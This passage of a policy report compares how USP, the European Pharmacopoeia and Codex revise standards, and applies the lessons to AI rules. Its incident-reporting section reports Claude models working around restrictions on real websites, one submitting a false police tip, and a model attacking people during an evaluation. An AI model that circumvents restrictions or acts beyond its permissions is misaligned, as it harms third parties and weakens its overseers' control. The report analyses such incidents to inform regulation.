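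USP's staff and expert committees can start a revision themselves as well as respond to outside requests. Under USP's 2026 rules, the work then goes as follows:

1. Staff assess the request and either start work or pass it to the expert committee. The rules set no deadline for this or for writing the draft.
2. USP publishes the draft in its online journal, *Pharmacopeial Forum*, which comes out six times a year. The public has at least 90 days to comment, and the chair of the Council of Experts can allow longer for a proposal that would affect many companies.
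3. The committee and staff consider the comments and revise the draft, again without a deadline.
4. The committee votes by ballot, and a majority decides.
5. USP publishes the final text, together with a summary of the main comments and its replies.
6. The text becomes official six months after publication, unless USP specifies another date.

The two fixed periods add up to about nine months, or about six for the Food Chemicals Codex, because its final texts take effect 90 days after publication. USP also has faster routes for errors and emergencies.

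The stages without a deadline can take almost as long as those with one. In September 2024 USP published a draft chapter on identifying fixed oils, such as olive oil, and took comments until 30 November, according to ECA Academy's *USP Responds to Comments on Chapter <202> HPTLC Identification of Fixed Oils*. The final text was in the first issue of the 2026 edition, which became official in February 2026, seventeen months after the draft. USP spent about eight of those months considering the comments, holding the ballot and preparing the text for publication.

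The edits to the fixed oils chapter added no requirement and made none stricter, so USP did not have to republish the draft. One commenter wanted clearer instructions on how to apply the chapter's three methods, and USP added a sentence letting laboratories choose a method when a monograph does not specify one. If the committee had told laboratories to run all three, USP would have had to republish the draft and wait at least another 90 days.

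Starting again can delay a revision by much more than 90 days. USP published drafts of two chapters on volumetric apparatus, such as laboratory flasks and pipettes, in the September 2023 issue of its journal. According to ECA Academy's *USP Chapters <31> and <1331> on Volumetric Apparatus again Published for Comments*, USP cancelled both drafts because of the comments and published replacements for a new comment period in the first issue of 2025, sixteen months later.

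The Chinese Pharmacopoeia limits the delay from repeated comment rounds by making later rounds shorter. Pharmaceutical Technology reported in 2019 that it typically allowed 90 days for comments on a first draft and 30 days on later ones. A company that profits from delay therefore gains less time from each extra round, but foreign companies found it hard to translate a draft and respond within a month.

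### The European Pharmacopoeia's three sessions

The European Pharmacopoeia's commission, made up of national delegations, adopts texts at three sessions a year, in March, June and November. Each draft first appears in Pharmeuropa, a quarterly online forum, and the public usually has about three months to comment. The secretariat is part of the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), a department of the Council of Europe. Under EDQM's procedure, the secretariat and a rapporteur (the expert in charge of the text) revise the draft, and a group of experts confirms it. The draft then goes either to the commission for adoption or back to Pharmeuropa for more comments.

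The unanimity rule in the Council of Europe's *Convention on the Elaboration of a European Pharmacopoeia* (1964) counts only delegations that cast a vote, and those delegations must make up a majority of the commission. A country with a mild objection can therefore abstain without blocking the text.

Despite needing unanimity, the commission adopted 32 new monographs, five new general chapters and 192 revised texts in 2023, according to EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines*. Agreement is probably easier because the expert groups settle most disagreements before a vote and few governments have strong political views about the purity of an antibiotic.

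Until recently, EDQM allowed about six months from adoption to publication and another six before a text came into force. In December 2025, it extended the second period to nine months, starting with the 13th edition (EDQM, 2025). Each edition now lasts a year and has three issues. Issue 13.1 came out in April 2026, and its new and revised texts come into force on 1 January 2027. Issue 13.2 was out by August, and the European Pharmacopoeia's *New Content, Issue 13.2* (2026) lists its changes.

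The extension gives laboratories more time without delaying the rules, apparently because the EDQM published sooner. Issue 12.1 came out in July 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TSO's *European Pharmacopoeia*, a publisher's sales page. Its successor came out in April 2026, with an effective date of 1 January 2027.

The whole route is still slower than USP's. European Pharmaceutical Review's *European Pharmacopoeia updates monoclonal antibody standards* reports that the commission adopted the texts in Issue 13.1 in November 2025, about 13 months before they come into force. Two chapters on dissolution testing took two years from first draft to legal force, although they followed the older schedule. ECA Academy's *Revised Ph. Eur. Chapters 2.9.42 and 2.9.43 on Dissolution Testing* reports that the drafts appeared in Pharmeuropa 36.3, the issue for the third quarter of 2024,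 and the texts came into force on 1 July 2026.

### The eight Codex steps and their shortcuts

The Codex Alimentarius Commission meets about once a year, and a standard normally has to come before it three times. Codex Alimentarius' *Amendments to the Procedures for the Elaboration of Codex Standards* sets out an eight-step procedure. The Commission first approves the work (Step 1). The secretariat arranges a draft (Step 2), governments and observers comment on it (Step 3), and a specialised committee considers the comments and amends the text (Step 4). The Commission can then provisionally adopt the draft (Step 5). A second round of comments (Step 6) and committee work (Step 7) comes before final adoption (Step 8).

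Anyone proposing new work must submit a timetable, normally of no more than five years. An executive committee monitors progress and can propose cancelling work that falls behind. The Commission can send a draft back to any earlier step or hold it at Step 8, and the old standard applies until the Commission adopts a new one.

The two main shortcuts each need two-thirds of the votes cast. The Commission can skip Steps 6 and 7 if the committee recommends it, which delegates call adoption at "Step 5/8". It can also put a standard on an accelerated procedure from the start, with final adoption at Step 5. In both cases it must consider how urgent the standard is and whether new scientific information is likely soon. The second consideration makes sense for a contaminant that toxicologists are still studying. In frontier AI, new information is always likely soon, so it would count against almost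 every fast-track request.

### How long Codex takes

*Codex in Motion* (Wieck and Grant, 2021) compares how long different Codex standards took. It cites an average of 4.2 years from FAO and WHO, with much shorter times for pesticide limits and food additives. Between 2010 and 2019 the Commission considered about 16 proposals for new work each year but adopted about 33 standards, because one proposal can cover a whole group of limits.

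Codex moved fastest after food scares. In 2008 Chinese milk powder turned out to contain melamine, an industrial chemical added deliberately, and contaminated products reached 47 countries. FAO and WHO experts met that December, and the Commission adopted limits in July 2010. A salmonella outbreak from Honduran melons led the Commission to approve work on hygiene guidance in 2011 and adopt the guidance in 2012.

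Without a scare, disagreement over a single limit could delay a standard for years. The contaminants committee began work on cadmium in chocolate in 2014. By 2019 most members supported 0.3 milligrams per kilogram for chocolate with less than 30 per cent cocoa, while the European Union and Norway wanted 0.1 to protect children. The committee recommended adoption at Step 5/8, but the Commission adopted the limit only at Step 5. Some African countries objected because their exports already met the EU's stricter limits, and they feared that a looser standard would harm that trade.

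A limit for aflatoxins in ready-to-eat peanuts was still at Step 4 when the study appeared, seven years after work began, even though Codex already had a limit for peanuts awaiting processing. Limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, had been stuck at Step 8 since 1998. Wieck and Grant chose their five main cases to contrast quick decisions with slow ones, so the cases do not show how common either kind is.

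### When consensus fails

The Commission tries to decide by consensus and votes only when the chair concludes that there is none. A simple majority of the votes cast is then enough to adopt a standard. In July 2012 the Commission voted 69 to 67 to set limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner.

Zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle, had been on the agenda since 2012. By late 2022, opponents of the proposed limits included the EU, the UK, Russia and China, while supporters included the United States, Chile, Uruguay and Zimbabwe (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts outbreak guidelines other standards debated*, 2023). That November, the Commission voted to adopt the limits at Step 5 but refused, in a separate vote, to change its rules to let them go straight to Step 8 (University of Reading, 2022).

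The chair then consulted nearly 90 members in search of a compromise, and the Commission returned to the question in November 2023. According to Leprêtre (2024), a food regulation specialist, almost everyone accepted JECFA's risk assessment, although Thailand and others wanted it to cover more of the organs that people eat. The main disagreement was over whether farmers should use growth promoters at all. Britain proposed a footnote saying that trade in such meat should take place only by mutual agreement, but other members thought this would create "second class standards". The Commission voted 86 to 51 to advance the limits to Step 8 and 88 to 49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions each time.

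JECFA's assessment had settled the scientific question, but the dispute continued because the opponents' main objection was not about safety. A further year of talks produced mostly the same arguments. Voting earlier would have saved time, but the EU would still have opposed the result, and a standard that a large importer rejects does little to harmonise trade. A two-thirds voting rule would have blocked the limits, since it would have required 92 of the 137 votes cast.

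For AI, this suggests letting experts settle purely technical questions, such as how to score a test, by majority vote. A dispute about whether companies should build a certain kind of system at all is more like the zilpaterol dispute, and more technical committee meetings are unlikely to resolve it.

Codex is also slow to take up new technology. In 2023 the Commission agreed that members could propose work on new food sources, such as meat grown from cells. In July 2026 it declined to approve an EU proposal for principles on analysing the risks of these foods, according to Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*. Instead it set up a working group to review existing rules and report to the next session, probably in July 2027, so the work cannot reach Step 1 until four years after the 2023 decision.

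### How often the books appear and how old the rules are

Some stages have no deadline, so to compare the bodies the table includes an assumed three months for writing a draft and another three for considering comments, voting and preparing the final text. This is optimistic, since the second of these alone took about eight months for the fixed oils chapter. USP's total is 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 15 months, counting the 90-day comment period as three months.

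| Body | How often it publishes | Who decides | Majority | Shortest ordinary time from proposal to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USP medicines standards | Drafts six times a year; official text in several issues a year | Expert committee | Majority vote | 15 months, of which 9 are fixed |
| Food Chemicals Codex | New editions and supplements | USP's food ingredients committee | Majority vote | 12 months to take effect, of which 6 are fixed; binds under US food additive rules only when the FDA cites that edition |
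| European Pharmacopoeia | Drafts four times a year; three issues a year | Commission of national delegations | Unanimity of delegations casting votes | 22 months, including 3 for comment and 13 from adoption to force |
| Codex Alimentarius | After each session, about once a year | Commission of member governments | Consensus, otherwise a simple majority; two-thirds to skip steps | About 12 months from approval of the work to adoption on the accelerated procedure, then national law |

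A pharmacopoeia can publish updates often while many of its texts go years without revision. *New Content, Issue 13.1* (2026) lists about 70 revised texts and nine new ones, while the whole European Pharmacopoeia has roughly 2,800. If the commission revises about 190 texts a year, as it did in 2023, the average text changes about once in fifteen years. Some change far more often because of a safety problem or a new method, so others must go much longer without revision.

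Rules can also stay up to date when new editions are infrequent. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the Japanese Pharmacopoeia issues a new edition only every five years, with two supplements in between, but can publish partial revisions on its website at any time. The age of the rule for their product is what matters to a company or a patient.

### Are technical bodies faster than legislatures?

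People often argue for giving rules to technical bodies on the grounds that these bodies can change them faster than a legislature or government agency can. The record of US agencies gives this argument some support. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and found that they took about four years on average to complete, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), it found that the 58 major standards the federal workplace safety agency issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average.

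The Codex average of 4.2 years is about the same as the first of these figures. USP and the European Pharmacopoeia finish revisions faster, but their typical revision is much smaller. Rewording a test for olive oil is far less work than writing a national rule on exposure to a toxic dust, which must survive a lawsuit from the industry. We therefore can't tell from the durations how much of the difference comes from the speed of the institution and how much from the size of the job.

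Legislatures can move faster than all of them when they want to. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force eight months after it was proposed, while USP's fixed minimum is nine months. Illinois's SB 315 will take effect less than eight months after its first floor amendment, but it had already spent about a year in committee. The original EU AI Act entered into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. Most bills never pass, and these examples leave them out, just as an average over finished Codex standards leaves out the hormone limits stuck since 1998.

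Technical bodies have a clearer advantage in the volume of work they can handle. The European Pharmacopoeia's commission adopted 229 texts in one year, while the workplace safety agency issued about two major standards a year over three decades. A legislature could not pass 229 amendments on laboratory methods. A standing body also has a date for its next decision, so a company that misses the June session knows there will be another in November.

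But a quick procedure does not help if nobody starts it. The European Commission, for example, has not used its power to change the AI Act's computation threshold in more than two years.

### Two AI tests against a fifteen-month cycle

Some AI tests have gone out of date in less time than a USP revision takes. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds reasoning tests, released a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of them and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted that month in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

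FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, lasted longer. The best score was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

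Suppose a standards body had started writing each test into a rule on the day of its launch, using the fifteen-month cycle in the table:

| Test | Launch | Near-perfect score | Time between them | Rule binds after 15 months | Rule binds after 9 months, with no wait after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | November 2026, on the adapted set-up | 8 months | June 2027 | December 2026 |
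| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months | October 2026 | April 2026 |

Under the full cycle, each rule would have come into force after its test had stopped distinguishing the best models (for ARC-AGI-3, at least on the easier set-up). Without the six-month wait, the FrontierMath rule would have been useful for about five months, but the ARC-AGI-3 rule would still have been a month late.

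These tests measure ability, so a high score does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous, and neither test measures whether it would help someone make a weapon or deceive its operators. A safety test might stay useful for longer, since developers have commercial reasons to raise scores on well-known benchmarks, but it might not, because abilities in general reasoning and mathematics may carry over to dangerous tasks.

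A safety test can also stop being useful for ruling out danger well before models reach full marks. Developers often use capability tests to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. That argument fails once the model does fairly well, perhaps at 40 or 50 per cent, and the developer then needs a harder test or evidence that its safeguards work. A high score still gives a regulator a reason to require those safeguards. The rule therefore needs to state in advance what happens when a model scores highly, so that the developer's duties continue while the committee looks for a better test.

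A rule's test questions and their difficulty go out of date fastest. The set-up needs updating almost as often, because changing it moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points. A body that can replace the questions or the set-up only once in fifteen months will sometimes be enforcing a test that no longer measures anything useful. Staff could routinely swap in equivalent questions in weeks, and a committee could vote on a harder set or a new set-up in a few months.

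Other parts can be revised at the pace of a pharmacopoeia. Rules on how to validate a test, report its error and record failed attempts should stay useful as models improve, and outsiders need time to comment on them. The definition of which companies the law covers can wait for a yearly review and a vote in the legislature. If a law put all of these in one document with one procedure, either the questions would be updated too slowly or the duties would be too easy to change.

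A standards body could also keep the fifteen-month cycle and have a new test ready every eight months by overlapping two revisions, started eight months apart. USP and the European Pharmacopoeia already run many revisions side by side. But a chemist revising the aspirin monograph knows what an aspirin tablet will be like in fifteen months, whereas the AI committee would have to set the difficulty for models that nobody has trained yet. It would probably have to prepare an easier and a harder version of each test and choose between them shortly before the rule took effect.

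## Changing a rule in an emergency

Overlapping revisions only help with changes that a committee can anticipate. But a regulator may suddenly learn that a medicine contains a carcinogen nobody thought to test for, or an error in a monograph may make good tablets illegal. USP, the European Pharmacopoeia and Codex each have a faster route for urgent changes, which cuts the public comment period, the wait before a text takes effect, or both.

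### USP's three fast routes

Under its 2026 rules, USP may speed up a revision "when necessary". The rules' examples are correcting errors, protecting patients, preventing drug shortages and resolving compliance problems. The expert committee must still vote unless a separate guideline makes an exception. That guideline covers three types of revision, called errata, interim revision announcements and revision bulletins.

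An erratum corrects published text that does not match what the committee approved, such as a reference to the wrong general chapter. USP published an average of 136 errata a year between 2018 and 2022, according to *USP Errata Process*, a presentation by Gaskin, one of its publications managers. About 45 per cent involved no real mistake and only clarified the text. A substantive error that affects many users has to go through another route.

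An interim revision announcement changes the text permanently, despite its name. It keeps the 90-day comment period and the committee's vote but usually shortens the time between publication and the change taking effect. On a USP list from 2024, 19 of 22 announcements took effect within 44 days of posting, compared with six months for an ordinary revision. The other three took effect between one and just over three years after posting.

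Revision bulletins are the fastest of the three for a substantive change. USP posts the new text on its website with the reason for the change, usually without publishing a draft first. According to USP's *Revision Bulletins*, USP posted one batch on Friday 30 May 2014, and the bulletins in it that dealt with compliance problems became official on Sunday 1 June. The rest became official on 1 July.

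USP allows the two-day version only if the change does not put another approved manufacturer out of compliance. This protects companies from a sudden new burden, but it also means the quickest changes will mostly loosen requirements. For example, if the FDA had approved an aspirin tablet with slightly more of an impurity than the monograph permits, USP could raise the limit in two days without giving patients a chance to comment.

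Nobody can appeal an accelerated revision or ask USP to postpone it. USP treats a complaint as a request for a new revision, which may have to go through the ordinary cycle. Correcting a mistake made in two days could therefore take more than a year, unless USP agrees to use a fast route again.

### The European and Codex versions

Under EDQM's *Guide relatif aux travaux de la Pharmacopée Européenne*, a rapid revision of the European Pharmacopoeia starts with a reasoned proposal from a national delegation, a national pharmacopoeia authority, the secretariat or the chair of an expert group. The expert group considers the proposal immediately, in writing, and meets only if it needs to. The commission then decides at its next session or by correspondence, generally without public comment. If the change cannot wait for the next issue, a Council of Europe committee on medicines publishes it as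 a resolution.

The commission can also suspend a text, or part of one, when a requirement turns out to be faulty. Whoever proposes this must assess how the suspension would affect users and recommend how the text could be restored. The secretariat can correct simple errors on its own, but it must inform the commission.

Codex's accelerated procedure is much slower than the pharmacopoeias' routes, because the draft must still wait for the Commission's yearly session. A committee may start the procedure by a two-thirds vote, subject to confirmation by the Commission, and the secretariat must tell members that the draft is being accelerated.

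| Route | What may trigger it | Public comment | Who decides | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USP erratum | Minor mismatch between the published and approved text | None | Committee has already approved the intended text | On the date USP gives |
| USP interim revision announcement | A change that should not wait for the ordinary cycle | 90 days | Expert committee | Usually four to six weeks after posting |
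| USP revision bulletin | An urgent change, including a compliance problem | Usually none | Expert committee, with some exceptions | Between two days and about a month after posting |
| European rapid revision | A reasoned proposal that shows the need for speed | Usually none | Commission, at a session or by correspondence | Date set case by case |
| Codex accelerated procedure | Urgency, as judged by two-thirds of the votes cast | One round | Commission | Once a country adopts it |

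### Nitrosamines in medicines

In July 2018 companies began recalling valsartan, a common blood-pressure medicine, because some batches contained a nitrosamine, one of a group of chemicals that may cause cancer. The official monographs had no test for the nitrosamine. European regulators opened a review the same month and extended it to related medicines in September, according to *Nitrosamine Impurities*, a presentation by Guiraldelli, a USP scientist. In December the FDA published interim limits for the affected medicines. The following March, it temporarily let companies sell losartan, a related drug, that exceeded one of those limits, to avoid a shortage.

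On 2 April 2019, the European Commission issued a legally binding decision that gave manufacturers two years to change their processes and set strict temporary limits for that period. The European Pharmacopoeia then copied the limits into five monographs, which came into force on 1 January 2020. EDQM's *Control of nitrosamine impurities in sartans* explains that the new text did not go out for public comment because it matched a decision that already applied throughout the EU.

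Regulators revised their advice in November 2020, and the pharmacopoeia's commission used the rapid route to follow them. It adopted new versions of the five monographs in February 2021, EDQM reports, and they became binding on 1 April, a day before the two-year period ended. EDQM's *Rapid implementation of the revised sartan monographs on 1 April 2021* (2021) gives the aim as matching the regulators' dates as closely as possible. The revision removed the temporary limits and made manufacturers responsible for controlling the impurities, with a new general chapter to help them test. According to a post on USP's nitrosamine forum, *Ph. Eur. Commission adopts revised general monographs 2034 and 2619*, the commission later agreed to delete the wording on nitrosamine control from individual monographs and put a paragraph on the subject in two general monographs.

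USP followed its ordinary process and took longer. It published a draft chapter in September 2020, the same month the FDA issued its guidance. The chapter went through public comment, revision by a subcommittee and a ballot (Jaywant, 2023). It became official on 1 December 2021 (USP, 2021), 41 months after the first recalls.

Even then, the chapter was not binding. USP numbered it 1469, and according to USP's *Identifying Official Text*, chapters numbered 1000 to 1999 contain no mandatory tests, even if a monograph cites them. The FDA could make the chapter compulsory, but only through an express legal requirement of its own.

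USP had good reasons not to write a binding test in 2018. The FDA already had interim limits and could press companies to recall their products, and the problem kept changing. Investigators found nitrosamines in ranitidine, a heartburn medicine, in 2019 and later in the diabetes drug metformin. A test written for valsartan in the first few months would have missed some of the chemicals found later. USP can act quickly when a test will catch the problem. In 2008, after contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, was linked to dozens of deaths, new USP tests for the drug became official in June, five months after the first US recall.

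### Melamine in milk

Slow reporting caused much of the harm in the melamine scandal. Sanlu, the Chinese dairy company at its centre, told city officials about its contaminated infant formula on 2 August 2008. Chinese authorities later said the city had not told the provincial government until 9 September. About 300,000 infants fell ill and at least six died.

Once the news was public, governments set limits within weeks. On 23 September Hong Kong capped melamine at 1 milligram per kilogram in food for young children and 2.5 in other food. Mainland China adopted the same two limits for formula and other milk products in October. In early October the FDA said it could not establish a safe level for infant formula, but in late November it accepted 1 milligram per kilogram.

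Experts convened by FAO and WHO that December judged that the limits many countries had introduced left a sufficient margin of safety. Codex adopted the same figures for powdered infant formula and other foods in July 2010, 22 months after the scandal broke. The early limits may have been good ones, but it would also have been awkward for Codex to choose others once several large markets had adopted them. The delay did little harm to consumers in countries that had already acted, but countries without the staff to set their own limits had to borrow another country's or wait.

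| | Nitrosamines, United States | Nitrosamines, Europe | Melamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recalls | July 2018 | July 2018 | September 2008 |
| First temporary limits | December 2018 (FDA) | April 2019 (European Commission) | September 2008 (Hong Kong) |
| Standards body's text | December 2021 (USP, advisory) | January 2020 (temporary limits), replaced April 2021 | July 2010 (Codex) |
| Time from first recalls to that text | 41 months | 18 months, then 33 for the replacement | 22 months |

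In both cases, companies and regulators acted first, and the standards body then issued a text that largely confirmed or organised what they had done.

### Keeping the fast route exceptional

A committee that can skip public comment will be tempted to do so whenever comment is inconvenient. Codex makes this difficult by requiring a two-thirds vote, and the European commission has to approve every rapid revision itself. USP's grounds for speeding up a revision are open-ended and restrain it less, so it relies more on its votes, its published reasons and its rule against sudden burdens on approved manufacturers.

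USP has also narrowed one of its fast routes, the erratum. Gaskin reports that about 27 per cent of its errata updated chemical names, structures or molecular weights, which are not official requirements. In July 2022 USP moved these updates to a scheduled notice that gives users six months to adapt. It could do this because it counted its errata by type and could see which were routine.

In Europe, a fast route can develop without a declared emergency. The commission may also skip public comment for "minor" revisions that nobody is likely to dispute. Pharmaceutical Technology notes that companies can still find these changes hard to implement because they first see them as finished text.

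None of the three bodies makes an urgent change expire automatically, and none of the procedures described here requires a full comment period afterwards. If a rushed text contains a poor limit, that limit stays in force until someone asks for a revision, and a company that benefits from a loose limit has no reason to ask.

### What happens after an AI incident report

AI laws set widely different deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will from January 2027 give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 already allows 15 days. California shortens this to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories to the EU's code of practice have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, and must follow up with further reports.

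A company that must report within 72 hours will often know little about the cause, so its report may lack detail. Fifteen days allows a proper investigation, but other companies could continue a dangerous practice in the meantime. The EU code's combination of an early notice and later updates is better than either deadline alone, provided someone at the agency reads the early notice and can act on it.

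A deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, also doesn't count the time a company takes to notice the problem. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

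Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. On the published facts, state law probably did not require it to report the episode. California's list of critical safety incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder does not obviously belong on that list.

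Even if Anthropic had been required to file a report, no rule would have changed as a result. California's Office of Emergency Services will summarise incident reports each year for the Legislature and the governor, and the Illinois agency will do something similar from 2029. New York's office might be able to add reporting requirements. The European Commission has the strongest power, since it can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. But that order would apply to one provider and would not change the general rule.

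Anthropic's suspension therefore applies only to Anthropic, which can lift it at any time. The danger extends beyond the company's own test set-up, since Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AI Security Institute evaluation. The first valsartan recalls in 2018 were also voluntary, but regulators then set limits for every manufacturer.

### A temporary order that expires

A public agency with the power to issue temporary orders could fill this gap. After a report like Anthropic's, it might require every large developer, for six months, to block unapproved websites during evaluations. The order would then lapse unless the standards body had adopted a permanent rule through its ordinary procedure. Developers would have a common rule within days, and the expiry date would give supporters and opponents a reason to produce evidence.

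US workplace law already lets the Labor Department issue an emergency standard without public comment if workers face a "grave danger", but the department must adopt a permanent one within six months. It issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down five in whole or in part. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked another, which required large employers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid or tested. An AI agency should expect similar lawsuits, especially if its statute does not define an emergency.

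Temporary orders can also outlast their purpose if they are repeatedly renewed. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration placed a whole class of fentanyl-like substances under the strictest controls, using a power whose orders normally last two years and can be extended for a third. Congress extended the order repeatedly until it made the controls permanent in July 2025. Lawmakers may have been right about the danger, but each extension let them postpone a decision on the details. To prevent this, an AI statute could allow only one renewal, and only after public comment.

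An urgent order may be wrong. A ban on live internet access in evaluations would prevent further false police tips, but it would also make the tests less realistic. Models might then recognise more easily that they are being tested, and evaluators would learn less about how the models behave in ordinary use. The agency would have to weigh these effects in a few days, with an incomplete report from a company with its own interests to protect.

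Officials or companies could also abuse emergency powers. Officials could claim an emergency to punish a developer that had criticised the government, or a company could press for an order that would stop a rival's launch. The power would be harder to misuse if each order had to cover a practice at all large developers rather than a named company, and if the agency had to publish its reasons the same day. A court should also be able to lift the order quickly. USP can leave appeals out of its fast routes because an accelerated revision usually affects only a few products, but an order to a handful of AI developers could hold up a whole industry.

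The power should also cover suspending a requirement, because a safety rule can cause harm. If a law had required developers to test models with live internet access, Anthropic would have had to choose between breaking the law and continuing the tests. The European Pharmacopoeia's suspension procedure would suit this case, since whoever proposed suspending the test would have to recommend how to reinstate it.

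## Bringing a revision into force and hearing appeals

Most revisions are not urgent, so standards bodies leave a gap between publishing a text and making it binding. USP usually allows six months, and the European Pharmacopoeia recently moved from six to nine. Companies use the gap to prepare, and opponents can use it to try to stop the revision.

### Who pays for the gap

If USP replaces the salicylic acid test for aspirin tablets, each manufacturer has to buy any new reference standard, show that the test works in its own laboratory, train staff and rewrite its procedures. If USP also tightens the salicylic acid limit, the manufacturer may need a new formula or better packaging, and must then store batches for months to see how they age.

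If the gap before a revision takes effect is too short, manufacturers bear most of the cost. Small firms suffer more because they spread the cost over fewer products, and patients may suffer too if a firm stops making a cheap medicine. If the gap is too long, patients keep taking tablets that the committee considers inadequate, and firms that improved their product early compete with firms that have not. When a revision loosens a limit, a long gap costs manufacturers instead, because they must keep discarding tablets that the committee now accepts.

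Under USP's general rules, a product that meets a published revision normally counts as conforming even before the revision's official date, unless USP has forbidden early adoption of that text. Without this rule, a company with several factories would have to switch them all on the same day. According to the American Pharmacists Association (APhA), states and accreditation bodies may also decide for themselves whether to enforce a current standard or a postponed revision.

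USP can also make a text official before anyone has to apply it. It published two chapters on metal impurities such as lead, with an official date of 1 December 2012, then postponed them to consider an appeal. In January 2013 it upheld the chapters and made them official on 1 February, but it proposed that companies apply them only from May 2014, according to BioPharm International's *US Pharmacopeial Convention Announces Revised Official Dates for Elemental Impurities Chapters* (2013). Companies then had a settled text to work from, but USP later moved the second date to January 2018 to match an international guideline, so old tests stayed in use for years after it had approved better ones.

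### Thirteen years of revising Chapter 797

Pharmacists compound a medicine when they mix or alter it themselves, for example to make a liquid for a child who cannot swallow tablets. USP's Chapter 797 covers sterile preparations such as injections, and Chapter 795 covers nonsterile ones. Both regulate the beyond-use date, after which nobody may use the preparation. A later date lets a pharmacy make larger, less frequent batches and lets patients collect refills less often.

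USP began revising Chapters 795 and 797 in 2010, when the official version of Chapter 797 was two years old. *What's New with USP General Chapters 〈795〉 and 〈797〉?* (Jensen and Serumaga, 2023) reports that a 2015 draft of Chapter 797 drew more than 8,000 comments and a second draft in 2018 drew more than 4,000. The 2018 draft of Chapter 795 drew more than 2,000. USP published the final texts on 1 June 2019, and they were due to become official on 1 December.

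On 31 July two compounding pharmacies and their trade association, now called the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding (APC), filed an appeal asking USP to withdraw or delay the new rules on beyond-use dates. Under the bylaws at the time, the committee that had written the rules also heard the first appeal. It rejected the request on 16 August. Sindaco (2019) explained the decision on the committee's behalf in *Appeal of Revisions of Beyond-Use Date Standards*. Members with conflicts of interest could discuss the appeal but withdrew before the final discussion and vote.

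The appellants then asked for a hearing before an independent panel. In *Notice of Further Appeal of Revisions of Beyond-Use Date Standards* (Shaffer, 2019), their lawyer accused USP of "secretly deliberating for years" and consulting the FDA extensively while withholding key information from the public. FDA staff routinely advise USP's committees, so the contact itself was not irregular, but outsiders cannot respond to advice they have not seen.

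USP's bylaws required it to postpone any standard under appeal, as the law firm Quarles & Brady's *USP Publishes Notice of Intent to Revise New Compounding Standards* (2019) explains. USP postponed both chapters on 23 September, and the old versions stayed in force. The panel held hearings in January 2020 and announced its decision on 12 March. It thought the dispute over beyond-use dates deserved more discussion, so it sent the chapters back to the committee, but it did not find that they needed revision. USP (2020) called these the first appeals to reach a panel in its 200-year history.

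The appeal concerned only the dates, but it held up the rest of the chapters, including stricter rules on training and hygiene. The committee had refused to separate the dates from the other provisions because Chapter 797 sorts preparations into categories partly by how long a pharmacy may keep them.

The delay also affected Chapter 800, which protects health workers who handle hazardous drugs such as chemotherapy. Nobody appealed against it, and it became official in December 2019 as planned. But under USP's rules it would have been compulsory only if another binding chapter cited it, and the chapters that did were suspended. Quarles & Brady's *USP Appeals Panel Grants Appeals to USP 795 and 797* notes that Chapter 800 remained informational, although state agencies could still choose to enforce it.

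An appeal could delay a chapter even if it failed. The panel rejected a challenge to Chapter 825, on radioactive medicines, which had been due to take effect on the same day in December 2019. The bylaws then required a new preparation period of at least six months, so the chapter could not become binding before September 2020.

USP held interviews, a roundtable and open forums, and in September 2021 published new drafts, which drew more than 1,000 comments. It published the final chapters in November 2022 and made them official on 1 November 2023, almost four years after the original date. According to *USP Compounding Chapters* (Jensen, Bassani and Sullivan, 2023), the committee allowed a year instead of six months to give pharmacies more flexibility, and USP encouraged them to switch early.

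### Sterility against access and cost

The committee was mainly concerned that pharmacies were relying on the wrong evidence. A study may show that a drug keeps its strength for six months, but not that every vial is free of bacteria. A sterility test examines only a sample from one batch on one day, and a result from one pharmacy does not establish sterility at another with different staff and equipment. Any microbes that get into a vial have more time to multiply the longer it sits on the shelf. Sindaco cited a report on the 2012 steroid outbreak as evidence of this danger.

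For non-sterile medicines, the committee objected to simple strength tests because some cannot distinguish the drug from the substances it breaks down into, so a decaying medicine can appear to be at full strength. It also saw little clinical need for use-by dates beyond 180 days, since patients usually return for a refill before then and most insurers do not pay for a six-month supply.

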